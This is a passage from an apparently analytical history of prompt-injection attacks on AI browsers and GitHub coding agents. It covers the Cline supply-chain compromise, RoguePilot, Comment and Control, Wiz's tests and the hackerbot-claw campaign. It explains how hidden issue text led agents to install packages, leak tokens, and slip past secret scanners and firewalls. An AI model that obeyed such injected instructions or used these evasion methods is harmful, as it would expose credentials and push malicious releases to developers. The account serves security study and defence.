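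OpenAI also says in the post that agents are designed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email. It mentions no such request when describing the resignation, so it is unclear whether the injection got past the confirmation or whether an attentive user could have stopped the letter.

OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against the attacks that succeeded and released one to all Atlas users. It also used the records to improve monitoring and the model's safety instructions. On another page, OpenAI lists further protections, including link checks, sandboxing and rewards for reporting new injection routes.

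The December post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. Attacks on Atlas continued, and researchers reported one that went through WhatsApp in the summer of 2026.

### Projected failure rates in a fuzzing study

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, October 2025) reports in its abstract that every browser and extension tested blocked simple attacks, but that by the tenth round "even the best-performing tools fail in 58-74% of cases". The body of the paper does not support reading this range as a measurement, so it does not supply the numbers that OpenAI left out.

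Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Cohen's tool starts from 248 templates for hostile pages. In 30% of rounds it picks a template at random. In the rest it favours templates that have worked before and has a language model rewrite them using the results of the last five attempts. This makes it an adaptive attack, one that changes in response to the target's behaviour. The tool opens each page in a new tab, activates the assistant and counts a success if the assistant clicks a hidden link within 30 seconds.

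The test is unambiguous because nobody has to judge whether the assistant's reply sounds obedient. But it misses attacks that put false statements or private data into a summary without causing a click. A click on a planted link is also weak evidence of whether the assistant would send an email or approve a payment.

The 58–74% range comes from a table of six unnamed products (two browsers and four extensions) and covers all of them, not only the best. Cohen labels the table "illustrative" and its success rates "projected", and introduces it as a model of how evasion "might occur". The agent in the study's demonstration was a simplified in-house simulation, and Cohen cautions that the results do not reflect any particular product's security.

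The paper's mathematics does not match the table either. Cohen gives the probability of evading a defence by round *i*, with an advanced model writing the attacks, as

*P(i)* = 1 − exp(−0.23 *i*)

This formula yields about 50% at the third round and 90% at the tenth, but the table lists 0–8% and 58–74%, respectively.

The paper lists successful attacks on the simulated agent in 5 of 100 rounds with Llama 3.1 as the attacking model, 8 with Llama 3.3 and 15 with an unnamed advanced model. The advanced model first succeeded in round 7 and Llama 3.1 in round 23. Cohen also presents these figures as example data, so they are at most weak evidence that stronger models write better injections.

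In the preliminary runs, Cohen added a rule that made the test agent ignore commands in a certain bracketed format, and those attacks stopped working. The fuzzer then found a way to express the command without brackets. The test involved only one simple agent, but it shows why a filter for known phrases fails against an attacker who can keep rewording.

### Can vendors ever solve it?

In the same December post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that outside experts consider the risks "a feature not a bug".

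The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published a similar view two weeks earlier. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, warns against comparing the problem with SQL injection, in which attackers insert code into database queries. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, but because a language model does not separate instructions from data, David C thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the same way.

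David C compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. He recommends fixed rules outside the model that restrict what the system can do, and is wary of filters for known bad phrases and of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

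OpenAI and the NCSC agree that some injections will get through, but they differ in emphasis. OpenAI's post is mostly about making the model refuse more of them, although it also advises users to stay logged out where possible and to give the agent narrow tasks. David C focuses more on limiting what the agent can do after it obeys one. He endorses a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's information should have no more privileges than that party.

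In OpenAI's example, the rule would have prevented the resignation, because a stranger who emails the user has no right to send letters in the user's name. But it would also stop the agent from reading the inbox and answering ordinary messages without the user's approval, and answering such messages is one of the main reasons to give an agent access to email.

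## December 2025 to February 2026: from the first warning about GitHub workflows to a compromised Cline release

On 4 December 2025, Aikido Security, which sells code and pipeline security scanners, warned that many GitHub workflows let text from strangers steer an AI agent that had access to valuable credentials. Seventeen days later, the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, set up a bot with this weakness. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, very probably using a credential stolen through that bot.

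### PromptPwnd and Google's issue bot

Aikido called the weakness PromptPwnd. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes workflows that put text from an issue, pull request or commit message into the prompt of an agent that has access to secrets and can edit issues or run commands.

The main example was the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, where Google used the agent to sort incoming issues. The workflow copied each issue's title and body into the prompt. The agent could run four commands, one to print text and three to view, comment on or edit an issue. It also had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token, and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could read and change issues and pull requests.

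Google had guarded against an older attack, in which a workflow pastes an issue's title straight into a shell script and shell syntax in the title can run as a command. Google stored the title and body in environment variables, which a shell can treat as plain values. But the prompt then included the contents of those variables, and a model processes text the same way whether it comes from a variable or is pasted in directly.

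Aikido's test issue began with an ordinary complaint about a login button, followed by a block of text that imitated guidance from GEMINI.md, Gemini's agent instruction file. The block contained instructions to edit the issue and put the API key and the GITHUB_TOKEN in its text, and the agent followed them. The agent had no command for contacting an outside server, but permission to edit a public issue was enough to publish the credentials. Unlike a GITHUB_TOKEN, which soon expires, an API key normally works until its owner replaces it.

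Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so it exposed nothing belonging to Google. Daelman writes that the same method could have leaked the Google Cloud token, but he doesn't describe testing this. Aikido reported the flaw through Google's reward programme for open-source software and says Google fixed it within four days. The post doesn't explain what Google changed.

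### Settings that admit strangers

By default, the agents that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for GitHub workflows run only when the person who triggers them has write access to the repository. The owner can lift this restriction by entering an asterisk, which means everyone, in the `allowed_non_write_users` setting for Claude Code or the `allow-users` setting for Codex.

Daelman calls the Claude setting "extremely dangerous". In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger a workflow with this setting could almost always obtain a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN. This was true even when the workflow kept the issue's text out of the prompt, because Claude fetched the text with its tools. Codex has another safeguard, which by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner. Daelman considers a Codex workflow vulnerable only if the owner has weakened both safeguards.

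Owners have a reason to use the asterisk. Most people who report bugs in a public project have no write access to it, so a bot that sorts bug reports has to accept theirs. The Anthropic example that Isbarov and colleagues ran also allowed users without write access.

Aikido also says that the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it doesn't name them or say how it counted them. Daelman writes that "only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths", and that some of the vulnerable workflows can be triggered only by a project's collaborators. Daelman doesn't say whether strangers could trigger the five companies' workflows, or whether Aikido had confirmed an attack on any of them. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that large companies had workflows with a risky pattern. Aikido also had a commercial reason to make the problem look widespread, because it offers a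 free scan for the pattern.

Daelman calls the work the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a build pipeline, but later in the post calls it "one of the first". The attack took place in a copy of the real Gemini workflow.

### Two break-ins that began differently

In two incidents from the summer of 2025 that people often group with these attacks, the attackers broke in through a conventional flaw and used prompts for AI agents only afterward. In July, an attacker exploited a build credential with excessive permissions to add a prompt to the code of Amazon's Q extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, and Amazon included it in a release. The prompt instructed the Q agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but Amazon said that a syntax error had kept it from running. In August, in the incident known as "s1ngularity", attackers opened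 a pull request to the build tool Nx with shell syntax in its title, which a workflow ran as a command. They stole a publishing token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and released versions of Nx that searched developers' computers for credentials, partly by prompting AI coding tools that were already installed.

### From an issue title to Cline's runner

Developers use Cline as an extension in their code editor or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added a workflow in which Claude answered and sorted new issues. Within days the security researcher Adnan Khan had found a way to get from this bot to the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that an attacker could do this by opening a single issue.

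Cline had used the asterisk setting, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot. It had also given Claude eight tools, including one that could run any shell command. The workflow inserted the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message, containing an instruction to install a helper package before continuing with the issue. The package's address began with the name of Cline's repository but led to a commit in an outsider's fork, because GitHub lets people reach a fork's commits through the original project's address.

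Coding agents often install packages, so the request didn't look strange. An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation. Claude chose to run the install command but never saw the script, so it couldn't refuse to run it. Khan tested this stage with his own API key on a copy of Cline's repository in which he had changed only a logging option. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made.

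Cline could have stopped the attack at this step by not giving its issue-sorting bot shell access. Khan recommends that such a bot be able only to read files and make the few GitHub calls it needs. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) compares Cline's setup to giving every GitHub user a shell.

Running code on the bot's machine would not by itself have let anyone publish a version of Cline. The GITHUB_TOKEN was sensibly restricted to reading the repository and writing to issues, so it could not push code. The only other secret directly within reach was the Claude API key. A reviewer who looked only at the bot's workflow might have concluded that the worst outcome was a large Anthropic API charge.

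### From the shared cache to the publishing tokens

The publishing credentials belonged to other workflows, which shared a cache with the bot. GitHub Actions lets workflows cache files, such as a project's dependencies, to avoid downloading them again on every run. All workflows on a repository's default branch can read and write the same cache, even if their files never mention caching. An outsider who controls a minor workflow can therefore use an attack called cache poisoning, planting altered files for a more privileged workflow to use later.

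GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and the bot's token lacked permission to delete one. But a repository normally gets 10 GB of cache, and GitHub discards the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds this limit. The attacker's code could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded Cline's genuine entries, then save altered files under the same names. GitHub used to clear the excess once every 24 hours, but on 20 November 2025 it began doing so immediately, which shortened the attack to a few minutes within one run of the bot.

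A workflow finds its saved files by a name called a key. Cline's nightly publishing workflow constructed the key for its main packages from the runner's operating system and a fingerprint of one file:

*key* = (operating system, "npm", *hash*(package-lock.json))

The file package-lock.json lists the exact version of every package the project needs, and its hash changes whenever the file does. A matching key therefore shows that the list is the same as when someone saved the entry, but not who saved it or whether the saved packages are the ones on the list. Cline's list is public, so an outsider could calculate the key. Willison (2026) writes that the bot's workflow used the same key as the nightly workflow, but the attack doesn't depend on that, because a workflow can save files under any key.

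The usual protection is to download packages afresh, instead of using a cache, in any workflow that holds publishing credentials. Cline already did this for its production releases, but its nightly releases, which let people try the latest changes, used the cache. They ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, and the planted code would then have run in a workflow that held three publishing tokens. One was for npm, and the others were for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores that distribute the editor extension.

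The nightly tokens gave the same publishing access as production tokens. Both extension stores link a token to a publisher rather than to a particular extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. npm can restrict a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of CLI release. If Cline had used a separate identity and package name for nightly versions, the stolen tokens could have affected only the people who test those versions.

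Cline later told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, and that this had reduced its exposure. But such approval applies only to the release workflow. Anyone with the publishing token can upload a package from their own computer without running the workflow.

These techniques were already known. Khan had published a post about Cacheract, his demonstration tool for cache poisoning, in December 2024, a year before Cline set up its bot. Aikido had just described the dangerous setting. Cline's mistake was to combine them. Researchers later described a similar chain that threatened releases of OpenAI's Codex.

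### Khan's reports and the release of 17 February

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email to Cline's security address. On 8 January he wrote to one of Cline's developers, after another researcher had tried to alert the team in its Discord chat. He messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the security address again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

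The next day Cline told Khan that it had also removed the cache from its publishing workflows and replaced its credentials. Khan then received an anonymous email from someone claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and he forwarded the information to the company. On 11 February, Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens, and that it had checked every release since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones. The company admitted that its response to his first report had been unacceptably slow.

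At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used an old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI. StepSecurity, a company that monitors package releases, detected it 14 minutes later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that earlier versions had come from GitHub Actions with a provenance record, a signed statement that links a package to its source code and build. Version 2.3.0 had no such record and came from an ordinary user account.

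People who installed the CLI without choosing a version received the unauthorised 2.3.0 for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. Cline marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later. Deprecation warns users but doesn't delete the files, and Plate (2026), a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found them still available when he wrote about the release the next day.

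Version 2.3.0 contained the same Cline program as 2.2.3, but the intruder had added one instruction to the package's description file. The instruction caused npm to install a second program, OpenClaw, for the whole computer. OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own machine and can use the terminal and read files.

Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent, citing its background service, which accepts commands and survives a restart, and a serious flaw in versions before 2026.1.29. Plate rated the overall impact as low because, as he told The Hacker News (2026), the installation neither sets up nor starts that service. His assessment fits what happened better, since OpenClaw would have sat unused on most machines until someone configured it. The flaw probably didn't matter either, because the added instruction was to install the latest version,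 which should have included the fix by mid-February.

The advisory on the release, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), also rates the severity as low. That is fair for the harm from OpenClaw, but it understates the access the intruder had. The same instruction could have installed a program that stole passwords from every developer who updated. An attacker with the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tokens, which Khan's route would also have exposed, could have reached many more people, because Cline had recently celebrated five million installs of its extension and many editors update extensions automatically. Cline replaced both tokens on 9 February, and Rizwan reports that an audit found no unauthorised version in either store.

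### Where the figure of 4,000 machines comes from

npm users downloaded the affected version approximately 4,000 times before Cline deprecated it, according to StepSecurity (Likhith). The Hacker News reported this figure correctly, but other accounts often say that the incident compromised about 4,000 computers. The vendor grith changed downloads to machines in the headline of its blog post, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), although the text still refers to downloads and cites StepSecurity. LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, repeated grith's account in March.

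The number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of affected computers. A build system may download the same package many times a day, and security companies download new releases to examine them without installing them. Some users also configure npm not to run installation scripts. But a company may download a package once and distribute it to many employees from an internal server.

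Ordinary traffic would account for a total of this size. The security company Socket put the CLI's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, according to an excerpt in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. That is about 4,300 every eight hours, including automated downloads. Microsoft's threat researchers observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in new copies of OpenClaw that day, so some of the downloads did lead to installations. Nobody has published a count of the affected machines.

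### Why the revoked token still worked

Cline published the advisory and the post-mortem, and Khan added the company's emails to his own post. These three accounts agree on when the release happened and what it contained, but differ in how much they explain about the token.

| Account | How the intruder obtained the npm token | Why it still worked on 17 February |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Calls the token "compromised" and gives no method | No explanation |
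| Khan | Presumes that someone exploited the flaw he had reported, but calls the entry point unclear | Quotes Cline's email: staff had deleted the wrong token |
| Rizwan | Explains the flaw and what an attacker "could" do with it | Gives the same reason, and adds that npm's token page showed no active tokens |

Rizwan's addition explains why Cline told Khan on 11 February that the old tokens were no longer valid. After deleting what they thought was the exposed token, staff checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which listed none as active. The exposed token was still valid but did not appear there. Rizwan doesn't say why, but Likhith recorded that a user account called clinebotorg published the release, and a token belonging to that account might not appear on the organisation's page.

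Cline should have run a better test after the anonymous email of 10 February, such as trying the old token to confirm that npm rejected it. The company has since adopted a rule that staff must check the credential itself and not just a management page. In an email to Khan on 17 February, Cline acknowledged that he had been right to doubt the first rotation. According to the post by grith, Cline found the mistake on 11 February and replaced the token again, but this conflicts with the company's own emails.

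Cline also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now relies only on trusted publishing, in which a workflow proves its identity to npm at release, so no one has to store a token. Likhith says earlier releases had already used this method. If so, it gave no protection while npm still accepted the old token. Plate advises maintainers to turn off token publishing when they adopt trusted publishing.

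This change would have prevented the release of 17 February, when the intruder had a stolen token and no other known way in. According to grith, it alone would have prevented the attack. But an attacker who can run code inside the publishing workflow may be able to release a package from there, under the workflow's identity, so keeping the cache out of that workflow would still have been necessary.

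### How firmly the evidence ties the theft to the injection

Khan tested only a copy of Cline's repository, and his tests show only that the first stage of the route worked there. The best evidence that someone else tried it on the real repository is a deleted issue. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered it from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. At 03:51 UTC on 28 January, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation opened the issue on Cline's repository. The title contained an instruction for Claude to install a helper package from a commit that Bargury traced to the account's fork. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues until 31 January.

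The issue's title closely resembled those in Khan's tests. Khan had reported the flaw to Cline privately, but he had run the tests in a public copy of the repository. He confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public until recently. Bargury thinks the attacker found the method there. The issue appeared 12 days before Khan's post, so the attacker can't have got the idea from the post.

Between 31 January and 3 February, several runs of Cline's nightly workflow failed when the clean-up after the checkout step stopped without producing any output. Khan recognised this as a trace that Cacheract leaves when its alteration of that step goes wrong, and says that legitimate failures there are extremely rare. He concluded that someone had poisoned the cache. He considered the issue bot the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that it had been used.

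The anonymous email came next, and a week later someone used a token that Cline itself describes as exposed. We would expect this order of events if the injection had worked. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's post. But the bot had been gone since 9 February, so an intruder who came through it must have taken the token before then and kept it.

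Several steps of the attack are still unconfirmed. No public log shows Claude running the install command from the issue of 28 January. Bargury could not recover the scripts that the package would have fetched, because the account had deleted them. The failed nightly runs indicate that someone had altered the cache, but they don't show that anyone stole a token from the runner. Cline may have logs that would settle some of this, but Rizwan cites none, and he describes the theft only as something an attacker could have done.

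It is also uncertain whether the account that opened the issue published version 2.3.0. Bargury states with "HIGH confidence" that the same actor did both. He investigated with Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code, and his working notes, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), include its draft report from 18 February, the day before he published his findings. That draft rated the claim that this account had published the package as "LOW", for lack of direct evidence. It had at first given medium confidence to the idea that Khan himself ran the account, but the tool changed the entry after Khan denied it. The ratings are therefore weak evidence, and the recovered issue is more reliable than the conclusions drawn from it.

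Bargury also believes that the intruder was a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw. The day before, the account had tried a different injection on a repository that New Relic had set up for researchers to attack. The choice of a harmless program also fits this theory. But a demonstration doesn't require installing software on strangers' computers, and if the account's owner was not the publisher, the account's history is not evidence of the publisher's motives.

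A prompt injection very likely led to the theft of the token. If someone had stolen it another way, for instance from a maintainer's computer, the injected issue, the poisoned cache and the email would be unrelated events within two weeks of each other, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible that a second attacker used the same bot, but the theft would still have begun with a prompt injection. The Hacker News nevertheless goes too far in writing that this is "exactly what happened". The AI Incident Database more carefully records that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the bot.

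## February to April 2026: attacks on the AI vendors' own GitHub agents

Between February and April 2026, researchers published attacks in which agents leaked credentials partly because of how GitHub, Anthropic and Google had built them, whereas in the Cline case the project's maintainers had switched off a safeguard in an Anthropic agent. In the same period, an account that claimed to be an AI agent tried prompt injection on live projects, and Claude refused each known attempt.

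### RoguePilot: an issue becomes a prompt

GitHub Codespaces gives developers a ready-made coding environment in the cloud, with GitHub's assistant Copilot built in. When a developer opened one from an issue, Codespaces immediately sent the issue's description to Copilot as a prompt. The cloud security company Orca Security used this to steal a repository's credential and called the attack RoguePilot. The Hacker News (2026) covered it in February, after GitHub's owner, Microsoft, had patched the flaw.

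Orca first tested a request for a dark mode that ended with an instruction to talk like a pirate, and Copilot complied. A developer would notice that line, so Orca moved its instructions into an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but Copilot still received.

Copilot was supposed to work only with files in the project's folder, and the GITHUB_TOKEN was in a file outside it. Orca had prepared a pull request containing a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. The hidden instructions led Copilot to bring the link into the project's folder and open it. Copilot's guardrail checked where the link was but not where it led, so Copilot could read the token.

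The attack extracted the token through a feature of the editor. Some data files include a web address where the rules for their format are stored, and the editor fetches that address automatically. Copilot created a file whose address pointed to Orca's server and included the token. Orca's researcher had already used this feature to attack Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor turned it off by default after that attack, but it was still on in Codespaces.

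The stolen token usually lets its holder read and change the repository. Orca calls this a full repository takeover, which is fair for a project where anyone with write access can change the main branch. A project that requires a second person to approve such changes would probably have suffered less damage.

A developer had to open a Codespace from the attacker's issue but did not have to ask Copilot anything. Orca says GitHub responded promptly and worked with it throughout the repair. In its report, Orca does not describe any real victims or specify which part of the chain GitHub changed.

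### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026), published on 15 April, described attacks on three agents that work on GitHub. "Comment and control" is a play on "command and control", the server through which an attacker directs hijacked computers. These attacks needed no such server because the attacker both posted the instructions and collected the credentials on GitHub.

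Guan, a security researcher, started with Claude Code Security Review, a workflow component from Anthropic that checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title straight into Claude's prompt and put no limit on Claude's tools. It also passed all the workflow's credentials to the program that ran Claude. Guan wrote a title with instructions to run commands and report the output. Claude did so, and the component posted the Anthropic API key and the GITHUB_TOKEN on the pull request as a "security finding".

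The credentials also appeared in the workflow's log, which maintainers rarely read. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, an article for The Register, that an attacker could then hide the attack by restoring an innocent title, closing the pull request and deleting the bot's comment.

Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action includes an issue's title, text and comments in the agent's prompt. The researchers posted an issue and a series of increasingly forceful comments. In one comment, they included a fake prompt section, labelled as trusted, that allowed the agent to share its API key. Gemini posted the key as a public comment.

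The third target was GitHub's Copilot agent, which works on issues that a maintainer assigns to it and opens a pull request with its changes. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) had already shown that an issue could make this agent insert a backdoor into a project. Guan wrote an issue that displayed a harmless debugging request and hid the real instructions in an HTML comment. Copilot followed them and put a file of credentials in its pull request.

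The Claude and Gemini attacks can start automatically when the attacker posts, while the Copilot attack starts only when a maintainer assigns the issue. But Guan acknowledges that a stranger's pull request exposes secrets only if the project has granted access, for example by using `pull_request_target`. That condition limits the Claude attack but not the Gemini attack, which used an issue and comments. The Gemini attack was therefore the easiest for a stranger to carry out alone, unless the workflow's author had restricted who could start the agent.

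Guan calls this the first public demonstration of a single injection pattern across three major agents. Aikido had described much the same pattern in December for agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, although its detailed demonstration used Gemini. The Copilot attack adds more to that earlier work because GitHub had built defences that did not depend on the model detecting an attack.

### How the credentials got past Copilot's three protections

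The first protection was environment filtering. Programs often receive credentials through environment variables, which are named values passed on by the program that started them. GitHub removed the sensitive variables from the shell where Copilot ran commands, but other programs on the same machine still had them, and the shell could inspect those programs.

The second was secret scanning, which checked Copilot's changes for credentials before they went to GitHub. The scanner looked for the fixed prefixes of GitHub's tokens. Copilot had saved the output in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, which removed those prefixes, so the scanner missed the tokens. LayerX had got data past Perplexity's leak check in the same way.

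The third was a network firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses. GitHub had to be one of them because Copilot delivers its work there, so the attack sent the credentials out in an ordinary commit.

GitHub could repair the first protection by keeping the credentials where the shell cannot reach them. The other two have more basic limits, since a scanner has to recognize every disguise and a firewall can't block the agent's normal output. These limits mattered more because the shell could read a file containing four credentials, including the GITHUB_TOKEN and a personal access token.

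According to GitHub's documentation as of June 2026, only users with write access can start the agent, and it no longer receives text in HTML comments or any comment from a user without write access. An attacker can therefore no longer hide instructions in HTML comments, as Guan did, but a maintainer could still skim an issue, miss a visible instruction and assign the issue to the agent. GitHub also requires a person to review Copilot's work before merging it. That guards against a backdoor but not against this kind of theft, because in a public repository the attacker can download the file before the review.

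GitHub now offers automations that start Copilot on a schedule or in response to an event, without anyone assigning the task. By default, they ignore events from users without write access. An owner who allows those events removes the manual assignment that Guan's attack depended on, but can still choose which tools the automation may use.

### Small bounties and no public advisories

Guan first reported the Claude flaw in October 2025, demonstrating it with a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether he could also obtain credentials, and he showed that he could. In November the company paid him $100 and raised the flaw's score on CVSS, a standard severity scale, from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. Both scores count as critical.

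Anthropic's technical fix was to block the command Guan had used to list running programs. Guan objects that other common commands reveal the same information, and argues that a reviewing agent should instead have a short list of permitted tools. He had not attempted a full bypass of the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

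The company also added a warning to its documentation that the component "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommended that projects require a maintainer's approval before workflows run for any outside contributor. Projects that follow this advice can't automatically review strangers' code, which they might most want to check for security problems.

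Google paid $1,337 and added text to Gemini's system prompt to discourage such leaks. Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent's tools had not changed, so the fix depends on the model following the new text rather than the attacker's.

GitHub at first closed the Copilot report, calling it a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then examined the agent's published code and found the environment filter, which showed GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the flaw as an "architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further.

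Lyons reported in April that none of the three vendors had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Guan told her that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable". The vendors did not answer her questions. The Next Web made the same criticism in its headline, *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

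Guan has the better case, especially against Anthropic, which had itself rated the flaw critical. "Kept quiet" is a little unfair to Anthropic, because its documentation contained a public warning. But people who had already installed the component would have had little reason to reread the documentation, whereas security tools can use a CVE to alert users automatically. The best argument against an advisory is that it usually directs users to a safe version, and none of the fixes removed the underlying weakness. An advisory could still have disclosed that weakness and explained which settings to change.

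Anthropic later did assign a CVE in at least one case. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reported in August 2026 that the company had issued several patches for another attack on Claude Code through a GitHub issue before assigning it CVE-2026-54316.

### Wiz's two tests

*The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the cloud security company Wiz, assumes that an injection will succeed whenever an attacker controls the input. Wiz therefore judges each agent on input control, which is whether only trusted people can supply its input, and blast radius, which is how far the damage can spread once an injection works.

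Wiz compared the defaults of four popular components:

| Component | Requires write access to start it | Can change files | Can run shell commands | Can push code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | Yes | Git commands only | Yes |
| Codex Action | Yes | Within its workspace | In a sandbox | Limited |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| GitHub's AI Inference | No | No | No | No |

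Claude Code Action controls its input by default, but an attacker who got past that control could do considerable damage. AI Inference lets the workflow's author decide who may start it, but has few powers for an attacker to misuse. Gemini CLI Action is weaker both at controlling input and at limiting damage. Claude Code Security Review, the component Guan attacked, also doesn't check who starts it.

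Wiz also found ways to bypass the checks in the Claude and Codex components when owners had relaxed those checks to admit bots. Both components recognised bots by name and did not check whether the project had installed them. Anyone can create a GitHub app and use its token to open issues in other people's repositories, so a setting that admitted every bot in effect admitted anyone. If the owner had listed a specific bot whose name was unregistered, an attacker could register that name.

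A more common setting allowed runs started by Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's dependencies. An attacker could get Dependabot to act on a pull request so that GitHub recorded Dependabot as the user who had triggered the workflow. In Wiz's test, Claude Code Action rejected a run started by an ordinary user and accepted the next one, which appeared to come from Dependabot.

On the second test, Wiz found that agents could expose credentials stored outside GitHub's secret store. Some workflows log in to a cloud service before starting the agent, and the login step saves a credential in an ordinary file. In a GitHub issue, Wiz asked Gemini for what looked like an inventory of the project's changes. Gemini declined to publish the inventory in a new issue but printed it, with the credential, in the workflow's log.

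Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the file contained secrets, but it had to read the file to find that out. By then the workflow, which had detailed logging turned on, had recorded the contents, and the credential leaked.

Wiz says it found risky configurations in repositories with more than 200,000 stars combined. Stars are bookmarks, so the total measures the projects' popularity, not how many people an attack could have harmed. OpenAI changed its component so that owners can allow individual bots by name, and stopped trusting Dependabot automatically. Anthropic changed only its documentation, which now makes clear that the bots an owner allows are not required to have write access.

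### hackerbot-claw and Claude's refusals

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public repositories. Its profile described it as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but nobody has independently confirmed this. StepSecurity's *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reconstructs the campaign from pull requests and workflow logs.

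The account's successful attacks used pwn requests and shell syntax in file and branch names, not prompt injection. In the worst case, the attacker stole a personal access token from Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and used it to make the repository private and delete years of releases. Sharma gives the number of repositories where the attacker ran code as four, five or six in different parts of the post.

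On 28 February, the attacker tried to manipulate an AI reviewer in the ambient-code/platform project by opening a pull request that replaced CLAUDE.md, the project's agent instruction file. The new version contained instructions to alter the project's front page, push the change and post a comment approving the pull request. A second pull request disguised similar instructions as review guidelines.

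The project's workflow made this attack easy to try because it used `pull_request_target`, fetched the fork's files, let any GitHub user trigger it and gave the run permission to change the code. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the replaced file as project guidance, but recognised the injection and posted a warning to the maintainers instead of following it.

Sharma says the attack would have failed even if it had deceived Claude, because the workflow limited Claude to a few commands for reading pull requests, listing issues and posting comments. Those limits would have prevented the changes to the code but not the false approval, which only required Claude to post a comment.

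Datadog, a monitoring company, was also a target. Its own report, *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes two issues that the attacker opened on 27 February in the repository for Datadog's main agent software. Both contained instructions for the Claude workflow that assigns new issues to teams, one to label every open issue and the other to change the file that lists who must review changes. The attacker had evidently studied the workflow, because the text named some of its defensive instructions and told Claude to ignore them. Claude identified both attempts and continued its normal work.

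In a different Datadog repository, the same attacker succeeded with a malicious file name. The workflow's token could write to the repository, but Datadog's rules stopped it from changing the main branch or approving a pull request. The attacker only managed to push a harmless commit to a new branch. Sharma therefore overlooks Datadog's rules in claiming that Claude's detection was the only defence that held in the campaign.

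Claude's four refusals are weak evidence about a more determined attacker. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's own estimates of how often an injection succeeds at least once when the attacker can keep trying. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 21.7% within 100 attempts, and for the smaller Haiku 4.5 it was 58.4% within ten. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

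*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

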